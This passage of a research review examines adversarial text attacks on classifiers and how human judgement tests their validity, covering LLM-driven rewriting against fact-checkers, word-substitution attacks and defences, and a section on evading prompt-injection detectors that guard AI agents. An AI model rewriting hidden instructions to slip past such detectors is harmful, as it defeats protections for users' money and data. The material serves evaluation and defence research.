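Even a few softened texts can distort a success rate considerably, because they are more likely than the others to change the detector's label. Suppose a program rewrites 100 toxic comments, and 90 of the rewrites remain toxic while 10 become harmless. The detector misses 18 of the toxic ones and correctly passes 9 of the harmless ones. The program reports 27 successes, but a third of them are not detector errors, even though only a tenth of the rewrites were softened.

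A better detector makes the distortion worse. If it missed only 9 of the 90 toxic comments, the program would report 18 successes, and half would be invalid. Checking a random sample of all rewrites would reveal the problem in only 10% of them, so the check has to cover the successful ones specifically.

### One rewrite without any queries

*Q-FAKER* (Na, Choi and Lee, 2025) uses a language model to attack classifiers that the attacker can't query. GPT-2 keeps the first half of a text and generates a new second half. A substitute classifier, trained for the same task on different data, steers GPT-2 towards words that should produce the wrong label. The attacker then submits one finished text.

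The targets were BERT classifiers trained on eight datasets. Na and colleagues compared Q-FAKER with character-level and word-level attacks that could make up to ten queries, and with CT-GAT, a text generator trained on the output of earlier attacks. These are the success rates on spam and on company emails that contain sensitive information:

| Dataset | Average length | Best character or word attack | CT-GAT | Q-FAKER |
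|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam (Assassin) | 309 words | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.1% |
| Spam (Enron) | 312 words | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Sensitive information (EDENCE) | 22 words | 2.5% | 4.1% | 54.6% |
| Sensitive information (FAS) | 29 words | 3.4% | 10.0% | 43.3% |

The older attacks did badly because ten queries are barely enough to rank the words of one short sentence. Q-FAKER's results depend heavily on the data. Half of a 300-word spam message still gives the classifier plenty of evidence, but a 22-word email cut in half has only about 11 words.

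The rewrite can also lose information from the second half of the original sentence because, as Na and colleagues describe the method, the generator continues from the first half without using the second. In their example from EDENCE, "both frevert and whalley were part of enrons office of the chairman" becomes "both frevert and whalley were part of the same enrons group". If the sensitive fact was that the two men worked in the chairman's office, the new sentence no longer reveals it.

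The automatic similarity scores are also low, averaging 0.57 on one set of toxic comments and 0.53 on another, compared with 0.82 and 0.84 for PWWS, a synonym attack. When Na and colleagues kept less than half of each text, the attack succeeded more often but similarity fell sharply.

A small human study had more favourable results. Four people labelled 50 original texts and 50 rewrites from each of two datasets. On FAS, they correctly labelled 84% of the originals and 82% of the rewrites, compared with 97% and 94% on the other dataset. They rated how well the rewrites preserved meaning at about 3.8 out of 5. Na and colleagues say the pairs were randomly selected, but don't specify whether every rewrite had fooled the classifier. If some had not, label changes could be more common among the successful rewrites than these figures suggest.

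Q-FAKER also worked against larger language models that had no special training for classifying the texts. On one set of toxic comments, it succeeded 42% to 44% of the time against three of these models, including Llama and Mistral models with about 7 billion parameters, but only 8.8% of the time against a DeepSeek model.

### Two language models and ten yes-or-no answers

*Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. One copy rewrites a claim, and the other revises the rewriter's instructions after each failed attempt. The attacker sees only whether the target labels the claim true or false, and has at most ten attempts.

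Bethany and colleagues attacked four fact-checking systems, which search for evidence about a claim and then decide whether it is true. Three use modern language models, and the fourth, ClaimBuster, is an older system that finds evidence by matching words. The researchers took 500 political claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact and used the attack both to make false claims pass as true and to make true claims pass as false.

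| Target | Accuracy before attack | Best character or word attack | Rewriting, fixed instructions | Rewriting, revised instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.2% | 1.2% | 14.6% | 20.0% |
| ICL | 71.2% | 3.9% | 20.1% | 30.4% |
| Verifact | 82.4% | 2.2% | 35.9% | 40.3% |
| ClaimBuster | 61.0% | 26.6% | 95.0% | 97.0% |

Rewriting alone produced most of the successes, and revising the instructions added 2 to 10 percentage points. Bethany and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with older attacks is uneven. Those attacks need scores, so they had to work on a substitute classifier, while the rewriter could test its texts on the real target. The 97% for ClaimBuster also needs care because it counts "not enough information" as a wrong answer, although a system that fails to find evidence for a reworded claim hasn't endorsed a falsehood.

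This experiment answers the old objection about speed, since an attack took 45 to 90 seconds per claim and cost about $0.30 to $0.50. Between 60% and 75% of the successes came within the first four attempts.

The objection that the rewrites may have changed the text's meaning is harder to dismiss. Each rewrite had to pass two automatic similarity checks and a grammar check, and GPT-4o had to confirm that the central claim was unchanged. Three people judged 200 pairs of texts to help set the similarity thresholds, but their agreement on whether two texts meant the same was only moderate to good (0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement). Nobody judged the successful rewrites, and GPT-4o was checking text it had written itself, so it may have overlooked the kinds of changes it tends to make.

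This gap matters because the successful rewrites were 28% to 54% longer than the originals, harder to read, and more likely to contain words such as "might", "some", "reportedly" and "potentially". Bethany and colleagues regard these changes as stylistic, but in fact-checking, a hedge can change whether a claim is true. For example, "The governor raised taxes every year" is false if he skipped a year, but "The governor reportedly raised taxes in some years" may still be true, in which case a system that labels it true is correct.

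As a defence, Bethany and colleagues had a language model simplify each claim and remove ambiguous qualifiers before the fact-check. The attack's success rate fell from 40.3% to 20.8% against Verifact and from 20.0% to 10.4% against Perplexity. If many attacks succeeded by adding qualifiers, the simplifier may have worked partly by restoring the original claim. It could also distort an honest claim by removing a "might" that the writer intended.

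### What human checks would settle

Readers would need to see every successful rewrite, or a random sample, without the originals and mixed with unaltered texts. Several readers would label each text, as in the study by Iyyer and colleagues. The unaltered texts are necessary because people disagree about those too. In the Q-FAKER study, readers mislabelled 16% of the original FAS texts and 18% of the rewritten ones, which is a small increase.

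The corrected success rate is then

genuine success rate = reported success rate × share of successes that are valid

If readers judged three quarters of the successful rewrites against Verifact to be valid, the success rate would fall from 40% to 30%. The actual share is unknown.

A second group should compare each rewrite with its original and mark any claim, threat or insult that has disappeared or become weaker, because a text can keep its label and still lose content. For example, an abusive comment that accuses someone of theft may still be abusive without the accusation, but it is no longer the message the attacker wanted to send.

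In fact-checking, the correct label depends on evidence as well as wording, so a fact-checker would also have to investigate the rewritten claim from scratch, without knowing the verdict on the original.

### Instructions that still have to work

For some texts, researchers can measure whether a rewrite kept the content by checking whether the text still has the same effect. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) studies AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as email or online banking. An attacker can hide an instruction, such as an order to send money to the attacker's account, in a web page or message that the agent will read. Detectors try to find these instructions before the agent follows them.

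Liu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the attacker's goal. An instruction softened so much that the agent no longer followed it would count as a failure, even if it got past the detector. They tested a fixed wording and an adaptive attack in which Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, rewrote the instruction over six rounds. Gemini was given the result of each attempt, but not how the detector worked.

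The table shows the success rates with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. AgentDojo contains fairly short tasks and AgentDyn longer ones. CAD is Liu and colleagues' own detector, which classifies each sentence using the user's request and the surrounding text as context.

| Defence | AgentDojo, fixed | AgentDojo, rewritten | AgentDyn, fixed | AgentDyn, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | 52.5% | 50.0% | 35.1% |
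| PromptGuard 2 | 56.1% | 49.7% | 48.4% | 35.6% |
| Segment | 53.8% | 22.9% | 45.4% | 32.0% |
| PromptLocate | 43.8% | 21.0% | 47.2% | 33.6% |
| DataFilter | 12.8% | 33.8% | 22.4% | 31.8% |
| ProtectAI | 7.9% | 16.0% | 7.1% | 13.2% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 26.7% | 4.2% | 17.8% |
| CAD | 0.0% | 8.0% | 3.5% | 8.6% |

Rewriting helped attackers get past the detectors that had worked best on the fixed wording. In AgentDojo, PIGuard stopped every attack with fixed wording, but more than a quarter of the rewritten attacks succeeded. The successful rewrites can't have been toned down into harmless text, because the agent did what the attacker wanted.

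Without a defence, though, the rewritten instructions succeeded less often than the fixed ones, perhaps because rewriting made them less forceful. An attacker can try both versions, so the higher of the two success rates against each defence is the safer estimate of the risk.

Liu and colleagues also trained CAD on paraphrases that a language model had written in advance, without testing them against the detector. Giving the paraphrases 1% of the weight in training cut the success rate of rewritten attacks in AgentDojo from 8.0% to 3.8%, and giving them 5% cut it to zero. The agent's success rate on ordinary tasks also fell, from 57.6% to 50.5% at the 1% weight and 41.7% at the 5% weight, because CAD sometimes flags harmless sentences and removes them. In AgentDyn, the agent completed only 3.3% of its ordinary tasks at the 5% weight, down from 36.7%.

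## Do word substitutions keep the meaning?

Word substitutions usually don't keep the meaning if every replacement must preserve it. When Morris and colleagues restricted TextFooler to changes that human raters accepted on average, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 15%. A year later, another study estimated that at least 96% of the successful attacks by four popular methods changed the meaning somewhere in the text. But readers still gave most of the altered texts their original label, so many of these attacks are valid under the looser definition, which only requires the label to stay the same.

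Earlier human evaluations of the attacks had few participants. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) counted two for TextFooler, three for BERT-Attack and six for PWWS. The questions could also be misleading. Morris and colleagues point out that people tend to call two texts "similar" if they share most of their words, as "I loved this film" and "I hated this film" do.

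### Setting the limits by human judgement

Morris and colleagues instead asked people how far they agreed that "the changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They collected ten ratings for each of 100 successful attacks per dataset through Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. TextFooler, attacking BERT on three sets of reviews, averaged 3.28. An older genetic-algorithm attack on an LSTM averaged 2.70. Both fell short of 4 ("agree"), the standard Morris and colleagues had proposed.

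In one of TextFooler's texts, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". In another, a film that was "hardly memorable" became "just memorable". The classifier's label for the second text changed from negative to positive, and some readers might also consider the new version positive.

In 50% of TextFooler's successful attacks, an automatic grammar checker also found more errors in the altered text than in the original. People shown a mixture of original and altered film reviews could tell which were which 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

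Morris and colleagues then built a stricter version of TextFooler. After asking people to rate pairs of words, they raised the minimum similarity between the embeddings of the old and new word from 0.5 to 0.9. With that limit, they generated texts at five levels of sentence similarity, from 0.95 to 0.99, and found that raters agreed on average that the meaning survived at 0.98. The new version also rejected any change that added an error according to the grammar checker.

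| Texts | Success, original limits | Success, strict limits | Meaning rating, original | Meaning rating, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| MR film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated | not rated |
| MNLI sentence pairs | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated | not rated |

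The word limit caused most of the drop in success. Removing it raised success again to between 53% and 87%, while removing the grammar check made almost no difference. TextFooler's high success rate had therefore depended on replacing words with only loosely related ones.

### From single substitutions to whole attacks

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) had workers judge word substitutions one at a time in *BERT is Robust!*. They used TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE to attack BERT classifiers for AG News and short Yelp reviews. For each attack, workers rated 100 word pairs without context and 100 substitutions in 11-word fragments with the changed word highlighted. They rated whether each change preserved the meaning on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), where 5 meant "somewhat agree". Ten workers rated each word pair, and five rated each fragment.

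| Attack | Average, words alone | Average, in a fragment | Fragments accepted | Estimated share of successful attacks that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% | about 4% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% | slightly less |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% | under 2% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% | about 1% |

The last column comes from a calculation. Hauser and colleagues call a substitution valid if its average rating reaches 5, and an attack valid only if all its substitutions are. If q is the chance that one substitution is valid, and p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words, then

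p(valid) ≈ Σ p(i) × qⁱ

TextFooler's q is 0.24, so an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid. With two changes the chance is 0.24², or 5.8%, and with three it is 1.4%. The total depends on how many words the attacks change. This invented distribution gives a result close to the published one:

| Words changed | Share of attacks | Chance that all changes are valid | Contribution to total |
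|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 24% | 2.9% |
| 2 | 12% | 5.8% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 12% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| 4 or more | 64% | at most 0.3% | at most 0.2% |

The total is just under 4%, and nearly three quarters of it comes from attacks that change a single word. Single-word attacks are uncommon. When Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler on the training texts, only 26% of its successful attacks on Yelp and 11% on AG News changed one or two words.

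### How reliable is the estimate?

Raising q to the power i assumes that the changes in a text are independent. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that this is false, but argue that their estimate is probably too generous. They suggest that a reader who sees several altered words in a sentence is less likely to accept it, even if each change would be acceptable alone. They also note that every attack except PWWS favours similarity when selecting the final change, so that change tends to be milder than the earlier ones.

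The second argument works against them when an attack changes only one word. That change is also the final one, so it should be milder than average. One-word attacks make up most of the valid total, so doubling q for them would raise the total in the example from about 4% to 7%.

Good substitutes may also be easier to find in some texts than in others. If q is 0.44 in half the texts and 0.04 in the rest, the average is still 0.24, but the chance that three changes are all valid rises to 4.3%, three times what the formula gives. These corrections could easily move the estimate outside the published range, but most successful attacks would still contain at least one change that raters reject.

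The fragments are another possible source of bias. Hauser and colleagues chose them because workers who compare two long documents may not bother to look for the differences, but a highlighted word in an 11-word fragment may also attract more criticism than it would in a complete review. Morris and colleagues also highlighted the changes but showed the whole passage. TextFooler averaged 3.28 in their study, which is 57% of the way up the scale, and 3.47 out of 7 on the fragments, which is only 41% of the way up. The texts also differed, so the format may explain only part of this gap. Neither average is high enough to count as agreement.

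Instructions to workers can matter as much as format. In a trial by Hauser and colleagues, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning. The researchers then added a note explaining that it wasn't enough for both words to fit the same sentence.

### Where the wrong words come from

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, looked for the cause by sorting the substitutes automatically with WordNet, which lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word. In a film review that says "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to express a good opinion, and WordNet lists "commend" as a synonym for that sense. It lists "urge" and "advocate" under a different sense, as in recommending that people stay at home.

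PWWS takes its candidates from WordNet without checking which sense the text uses. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 words that PWWS replaced in 4,140 successful attacks on a BERT news classifier. They found that 20.2% of the substitutes were synonyms for the right sense and 75.4% were synonyms for a wrong one. (An appendix gives slightly lower figures, 16.2% and 73.2%.) In one news item about a scientist who had analysed a politician's blood, PWWS replaced "blood" with "lineage". This explains why PWWS scored nearly as well as TextFooler when Hauser's workers saw the words alone, but fell behind when they saw the context.

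Other attacks choose from even fewer synonyms. Chiang and Lee listed the top 30 candidate replacements from three sources for words that TextFooler had changed in news items. The table shows the average number of each kind of candidate.

| Source of candidates | Right-sense synonyms | Wrong-sense synonyms | Antonyms | Other forms of the word | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted embeddings (TextFooler) | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
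| BERT, original word hidden (BERT-Attack) | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, original word visible (BAE) | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

A word's embedding always has 30 nearest neighbours, even if the word has only one or two true synonyms, so the rest are merely related words. For "team", the neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings include "squad", but also "equipments", "computer" and "chore". When "team" was hidden in a headline about a private space launch, BERT's predictions included "investor", "helicopter" and "charity".

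Nobody rated the large "other words" group, so it needs some caution. Chiang and Lee require a substitute to at least share a WordNet entry with the original word, but a word can suit its context without being listed there. *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution* (2025) argues that the best replacement fits the whole sentence, and that pure synonyms can be inadequate. When the researchers replaced words in a classification dataset this way, the classifier performed almost as well as before. This suggests that good replacements seldom cause errors by accident, but the researchers weren't trying to fool the classifier, so the test doesn't rule out rare substitutes that would.

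People also struggle to find substitutes that fool a classifier and keep the meaning. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) found in a sentiment experiment that attacks written by people preserved the original sentiment less well than attacks by algorithms, and read about as naturally. Better software for choosing words may therefore not be enough to solve the problem.

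### Why similarity scores miss the errors

The attacks are meant to filter out bad substitutions by measuring similarity. Hauser and colleagues found that raters were more likely to accept a substitution if the two words, or the two texts, had a high similarity score. But each measure misses certain kinds of bad substitution, and the search can end up selecting those.

Chiang and Lee measured how well a threshold on word similarity separates right-sense synonyms from each kind of bad substitute. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance.

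| Bad substitute | Separation from right-sense synonyms |
|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.980 |
| Random rare word | 0.919 |
| Random common word | 0.900 |
| Synonym for a wrong sense | 0.627 |
| Another form of the same word | 0.433 |

Filtering substitutes with counter-fitted embeddings removes antonyms but does little to remove words that fit a different sense of the original, because each word has the same embedding in every sentence. "Recommend", for example, has to lie near both "commend" and "urge". Other forms of the same word, such as "recommends", lie closer to the original than its true synonyms do, so a stricter similarity threshold favours them.

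Sentence encoders take context into account but have trouble telling antonyms from synonyms. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words in each news item and measured its similarity to the original with the encoder that TextFooler uses. Antonyms scored almost as high as synonyms. Even replacements with random common words mostly kept the similarity above 0.80, and many attacks use a minimum of about 0.85 or lower.

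Simple arithmetic shows why one wrong word makes so little difference. TextFooler compares a window of 15 words around each change. Imagine an encoder that just adds up the embeddings of those words, and suppose that all the embeddings have the same length and are unrelated to one another. Replacing k words with unrelated ones then gives

cosine similarity = (15 − k) / 15

A single nonsensical substitution leaves a similarity of 14/15 (0.933), above TextFooler's threshold of 0.878. An antonym would score even higher, because it tends to appear in the same contexts as the original word and so usually has a similar embedding. Real encoders are more sophisticated, but Chiang and Lee note that most never learned to distinguish sentences that share nearly all their words. Two encoders trained on human similarity ratings were better at separating antonyms from synonyms, but the one examined most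 closely still had difficulty with substitutes that matched the wrong sense of the original word.

Hauser and colleagues also found that the TextFooler program they tested compared each new version of a text with the previous version instead of the original. In the simplified example, each of five successive changes would pass with a score of 0.933, although the final text would score only 0.667 against the original. Comparing every version with the original at the same threshold cut TextFooler's success rate from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp.

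A high similarity threshold isn't enough to preserve meaning. BAE has the highest threshold of the four attacks, a sentence similarity of 0.936, but Hauser's workers rated its substitutions lowest.

### Does the label survive?

A word substitution can change a text's meaning without changing its correct label. TextFooler changed a headline about a second private team setting a launch date to "Second Privy Remit Set Lanza Timeline for Hummanitarian Spaceflight". This is close to gibberish, but an editor would probably still file it under science and technology. In an example from Singh and colleagues, the attack A2T changes "Wednesday" to "Thursday", which makes the report inaccurate but leaves it in the same news category.

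Dyrmishi and colleagues directly tested how people label altered reviews, using 378 participants and nine word-level attacks on sentiment classifiers. The texts were film and service reviews of up to 50 words. Each participant first labelled five altered and five unaltered reviews, in random order, as positive or negative, and said whether a person had written each one or a computer had altered it. Later, they compared other altered reviews with the originals and rated from 1 to 4 how well the meaning was preserved. The table shows five of the attacks.

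| Text | Given the correct label | Judged computer-altered | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people would put 28% of the altered texts in a different class. Participants also mislabelled 11% of the unaltered reviews, so the 28% figure overstates the effect of the attacks, which is about 17 percentage points.

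Participants labelled TextFooler's texts almost as accurately as the originals, and the difference was not statistically significant, although by Hauser's standard about 96% of its successful attacks are invalid. Both results can be true because a text can change meaning but keep its sentiment. For example, TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", which is strange English and means something else, but still sounds vaguely positive. However, Xu and colleagues' raters thought that only 69% of TextFooler's film reviews kept their label.

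With BAE and CLARE, participants did little better than chance. Their texts aroused less suspicion than TextFooler's, possibly because both attacks use a language model to find words that fit the sentence. But the substitutions often changed the sentiment, in which case the classifier's new label is correct.

The number of changed words had no measurable effect on whether participants gave the correct label. Hauser's formula therefore shouldn't be used to estimate how many texts keep their labels, because in it every additional change sharply reduces the chance of success. More changes did make the texts less clear, less faithful to the original and more suspicious.

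Participants who thought that a computer had altered a review identified 45.3% of the changed words, and 52.4% in a separate task where they knew how many there were. Li and colleagues' workers found less than a third of TextBugger's changes, which include typos. The questions differed between the two studies, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they don't support the idea that readers notice typos and overlook substitutions. Suspicion seemed to depend most on clarity. Participants suspected 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they found unclear, and only 25.5% of those they found very clear.

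The study may overstate how suspicious ordinary readers would be, because participants read in the questionnaire that a program had replaced words in some texts. The study also used equal numbers of texts from each level of alteration, up to 40% of the words, so it may have included more heavily edited texts than an attack would normally produce. Since all the texts were reviews, the results provide little evidence about tasks in which changing one fact can change the label.

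### How many attacks survive stricter limits?

Defenders of word substitution can reply that these studies criticise careless settings rather than the attack itself. If an attacker uses stricter limits or changes fewer words, some valid examples remain. Morris and colleagues' strict version of TextFooler still fooled BERT on 5% to 15% of the texts it had classified correctly, depending on the dataset. Hauser and colleagues think those limits too strict, because they also exclude many substitutions that raters accepted. They tried several intermediate settings, always comparing the altered text with the original:

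| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | Success on AG News | Success on Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 7.5% | 11.1% |

Nobody rated the texts from these intermediate settings, so the share of valid attacks among them is unknown. A reasonable estimate is that attacks that mostly keep the meaning succeed on 5% to 15% of inputs, and perhaps more on Yelp. Hauser and colleagues would consider that useful, since they write that a success rate of 10–20% with valid examples is worth much more than 80–90% with nonsensical words.

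Some texts behind their estimate of 96% invalid attacks could still be open to valid ones, because TextFooler stops at the first version that fools the classifier, even if a more faithful one exists. A more thorough search can find a few of these more faithful versions. On MR film reviews, a genetic search under Morris's strict limits succeeded 12.0% of the time, compared with 10.6% for TextFooler's greedy search, but it took over 4,400 queries per text instead of 27.

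Many of the surviving attacks don't use synonyms. Chiang and Lee classified 1,227 substitutions that the strict version of TextFooler made in news items. Only 4.3% were synonyms for the right sense of the original word, while 43.2% were other forms of the same word. For example, "Recall Vote" became "Recall Voted", and "world oil market" became "world oil marketed". This is expected, because a high threshold for word similarity favours other forms of a word over its synonyms.

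The grammar checker should have stopped such changes, but it misses many. Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs into the wrong form in each of 1,039 correct news items, and the checker found an average of only 0.97 errors per item. It did not flag "IBM to hires even more new workers".

A reader can still understand "Recall Voted", so these attacks may well keep both the meaning and the label. But the result is no longer grammatical, and correct grammar was supposed to distinguish word substitution from a typo. A character-level attack could also change "vote" to "voted" by adding one letter.

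Changing fewer words is a more promising way to keep the meaning. Xu and colleagues' single-word attack, SP-Attack, succeeded on most texts, and raters judged that about nine in ten of the altered versions kept their label. However, the raters judged only the label, and changing one word can alter a fact without changing the label.

Researchers can also adjust an attack until people accept its output. *PromptRobust* (2023) tuned the settings of several attacks and showed 100 altered texts to five evaluators, who accepted at least 85% of them as equivalent to the originals. But those texts were instructions to language models rather than inputs to a classifier, and the evaluators had relevant expertise. An instruction such as "classify this review as positive or negative" may be more likely to keep its meaning when reworded than the review itself.

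### Human judgements since 2025

Newer attacks can still score well on automatic measures even when people rate the results poorly. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses a language model to suggest replacements and can also delete words. It explores several promising sequences of changes at once, then chooses the successful version with the highest automatic similarity score. Against a fact-checking classifier trained to resist attacks, it succeeded almost every time, with an average similarity of 0.84 out of 1.

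The organisers of a 2024 competition had people judge a sample of the attack's texts, nearly all of which targeted this classifier. The judges rated 7% as preserving the original meaning, 63% as changing it and 30% as nonsensical. This was the worst result among the entries, so it doesn't represent every recent method. Fazla and colleagues suspect that the language model supplied antonyms and other words that fit the sentence but changed the claim, and that deletions produced much of the nonsense. Many of the attack's successes may therefore not be classifier errors.

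Large language models may be able to suggest better substitutes. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) proposed using them because earlier word-level attacks often failed to preserve meaning. In a later blog post, *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks*, Dyrmishi cautions that the study of 378 participants predates the recent surge in such models, whose fluent text may look much less suspicious.

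Researchers have also started to use language models as judges. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, present a word-substitution attack for attackers who see only labels and can make few queries. The attack combines sentence similarity, the number of changes, grammar and fluency into a single quality score. They report that a language model judged its texts more faithful and easier to understand than those of competing attacks. Such a comparison can rank attacks, but it does not show that the best one meets a human standard. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) compared human and language-model judges on news titles altered by synonym attacks, and questioned the models' judgments because they may not have seen such abnormal text in training.

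## Are word substitutions harder to defend against than typos?

In 2025, one team tested 13 existing defences against typos and word substitutions on the same collection of tweets, and 11 did about equally well against each. Published defences stop more than 90% of word substitutions, at least when the attacker ignores the defence. Researchers often set typos aside because software can correct them, but by that standard they would have to set word substitutions aside too.

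Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) apply the standard unevenly in *RTD-Guard*. They test only word-level attacks, arguing that spell checkers often filter out typos easily and that sentence-level attacks have low success rates and preserve meaning poorly. To support the claim about sentence-level attacks, they cite papers on universal triggers by Behjati, Song and their colleagues, although Song's eight-word trigger made a classifier wrong on more than 90% of negative film reviews. They report that their detector catches at least 96% of word-level attacks in every test, with false alarms on 10% of ordinary texts. By their reasoning about typos, this result would be a reason to ignore word substitution too.

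### Training on random substitutions

Hauser and colleagues, whose raters rejected most of TextFooler's substitutions, also built a two-step defence. The first step is to train the classifier on both the original texts and altered copies. To alter a text, they use gradients to find the 40% of words that most influence the result, excluding very common words, and replace each with a random word whose counter-fitted embedding has a similarity above 0.5 to the original's.

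Attacks tend to use the less similar substitutes, so the program favours them too:

probability of a substitute = (1 − its similarity) ÷ sum of (1 − similarity) over all candidates

If three candidates have similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, the program picks them with probabilities of 12.5%, 37.5% and 50%.

In the second step, when a new text arrives, the program makes eight copies of it, replaces 40% of the words in each at random, adds up the classifier's raw scores for each label, and chooses the label with the highest total. An attack depends on a few carefully chosen words, and random replacement removes many of them. Suppose the classifier scores "positive" 2 points higher than "negative" on five copies of an attacked review, and "negative" 1 point higher on the other three. The program then chooses "positive", whose total is 7 points higher.

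The table gives attack success rates against BERT:

| Texts | Defence | Accuracy, no attack | TextFooler | PWWS | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | None | 94.57% | 84.99% | 16.38% | 20.72% |
| | Training only | 94.82% | 52.37% | 10.73% | 18.61% |
| | Random copies only | 87.89% | 10.32% | 5.00% | 5.59% |
| | Both | 93.84% | 3.93% | 2.55% | 3.73% |
| Yelp | None | 97.31% | 90.47% | 33.26% | 49.53% |
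| | Training only | 97.10% | 29.79% | 10.52% | 16.49% |
| | Random copies only | 94.50% | 6.07% | 5.22% | 7.35% |
| | Both | 96.59% | 4.37% | 2.54% | 4.86% |

The random copies provide most of the protection, but used alone they lower accuracy on ordinary news by nearly seven points. A classifier trained on such copies classifies them much more accurately, and the full defence lowers accuracy by less than one point on either dataset.

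Training on random substitutions is also faster. It took five and a half hours on AG News, compared with 160 hours for adversarial training that generated new attacks as it went. The slower method gave better protection on AG News, where it cut TextFooler's success rate to 34.54%, but worse protection on Yelp, where the rate was 59.52%. Hauser and colleagues stopped the Yelp run early, so longer training may have improved that result.

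Crude training on random substitutions may work because attacks replace common words with rare ones. In the AG News training texts, the median word that TextFooler replaced occurs 736 times and the median substitute only 18 times. On Yelp the figures are 4,240 and 19. A classifier has little chance to learn what a word means from 18 examples, and random substitution gives it more examples of rare words.

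Training a classifier on texts with 40% of their words replaced at random seems to give it some protection against a stricter attack, even though such texts are often nonsense. Hauser and colleagues tested this with the corrected TextFooler, which compares every altered text with the original. The training cut the attack's success rate from 24.95% to 16.11% on AG News and from 49.22% to 13.74% on Yelp, although nobody checked whether people would accept the attack's texts.

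### Two advantages for the defender

Like the spelling correctors, the defence benefited from knowledge of the attack. Hauser and colleagues always set its similarity threshold to match the attack's, so the classifier trained on the same list of substitutes that the attacker could use. TextFooler already has a threshold of 0.5, but PWWS and BERT-Attack have none, so the researchers added one. On AG News, adding the threshold cut PWWS's success rate from 64.95% to 16.38% and BERT-Attack's from 79.43% to 20.72%, even without a defence.

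The limit is reasonable if substitutions must preserve meaning, because it mostly excludes poor substitutes. But an attacker who only needs an insult to remain insulting can use some of the excluded words. The five limits on typos had the same weakness.

The attacks also ignored the second step. TextFooler searched for texts that fooled the trained classifier, and only then did the researchers apply the random copies to its successes. The copies reversed 92.5% of them, which gives the final figure:

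52.37% × (1 − 0.925) ≈ 3.93%

Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker would query the whole system, but they leave that test to future work. They expect the attack to remain difficult because random copies make it harder to tell which words matter. That is plausible, but spelling correctors also looked strong until Charmer searched for typos that got past both the corrector and the classifier.

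Random copies may give the attacker extra chances, since the system can reject a text once and accept it the next time. If every attacked text had an independent 4% chance of passing each time, an attacker who submitted the same text 20 times would have a 56% chance of getting it through at least once. If the same few texts passed every time, resubmitting a rejected text wouldn't help. The published success rates don't distinguish between these cases.

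### Guarantees that end at the list

A defender can prove that no permitted substitution changes the label, and so doesn't have to guess how the attacker will search. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues do this in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) with interval bound propagation, the range calculation described earlier. The program calculates the range of possible values in the network's first layer, uses it to calculate the range in the next, and continues to the final output.

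In an invented example, "fantastic" has two permitted substitutes. Each word has two numbers, a and b, and one unit in the network computes 2a − b.

| Word | a | b | 2a − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| fantastic | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| terrific | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| fabulous | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Range in the proof | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.3 to 0.6 | 1.0 to 2.1 |

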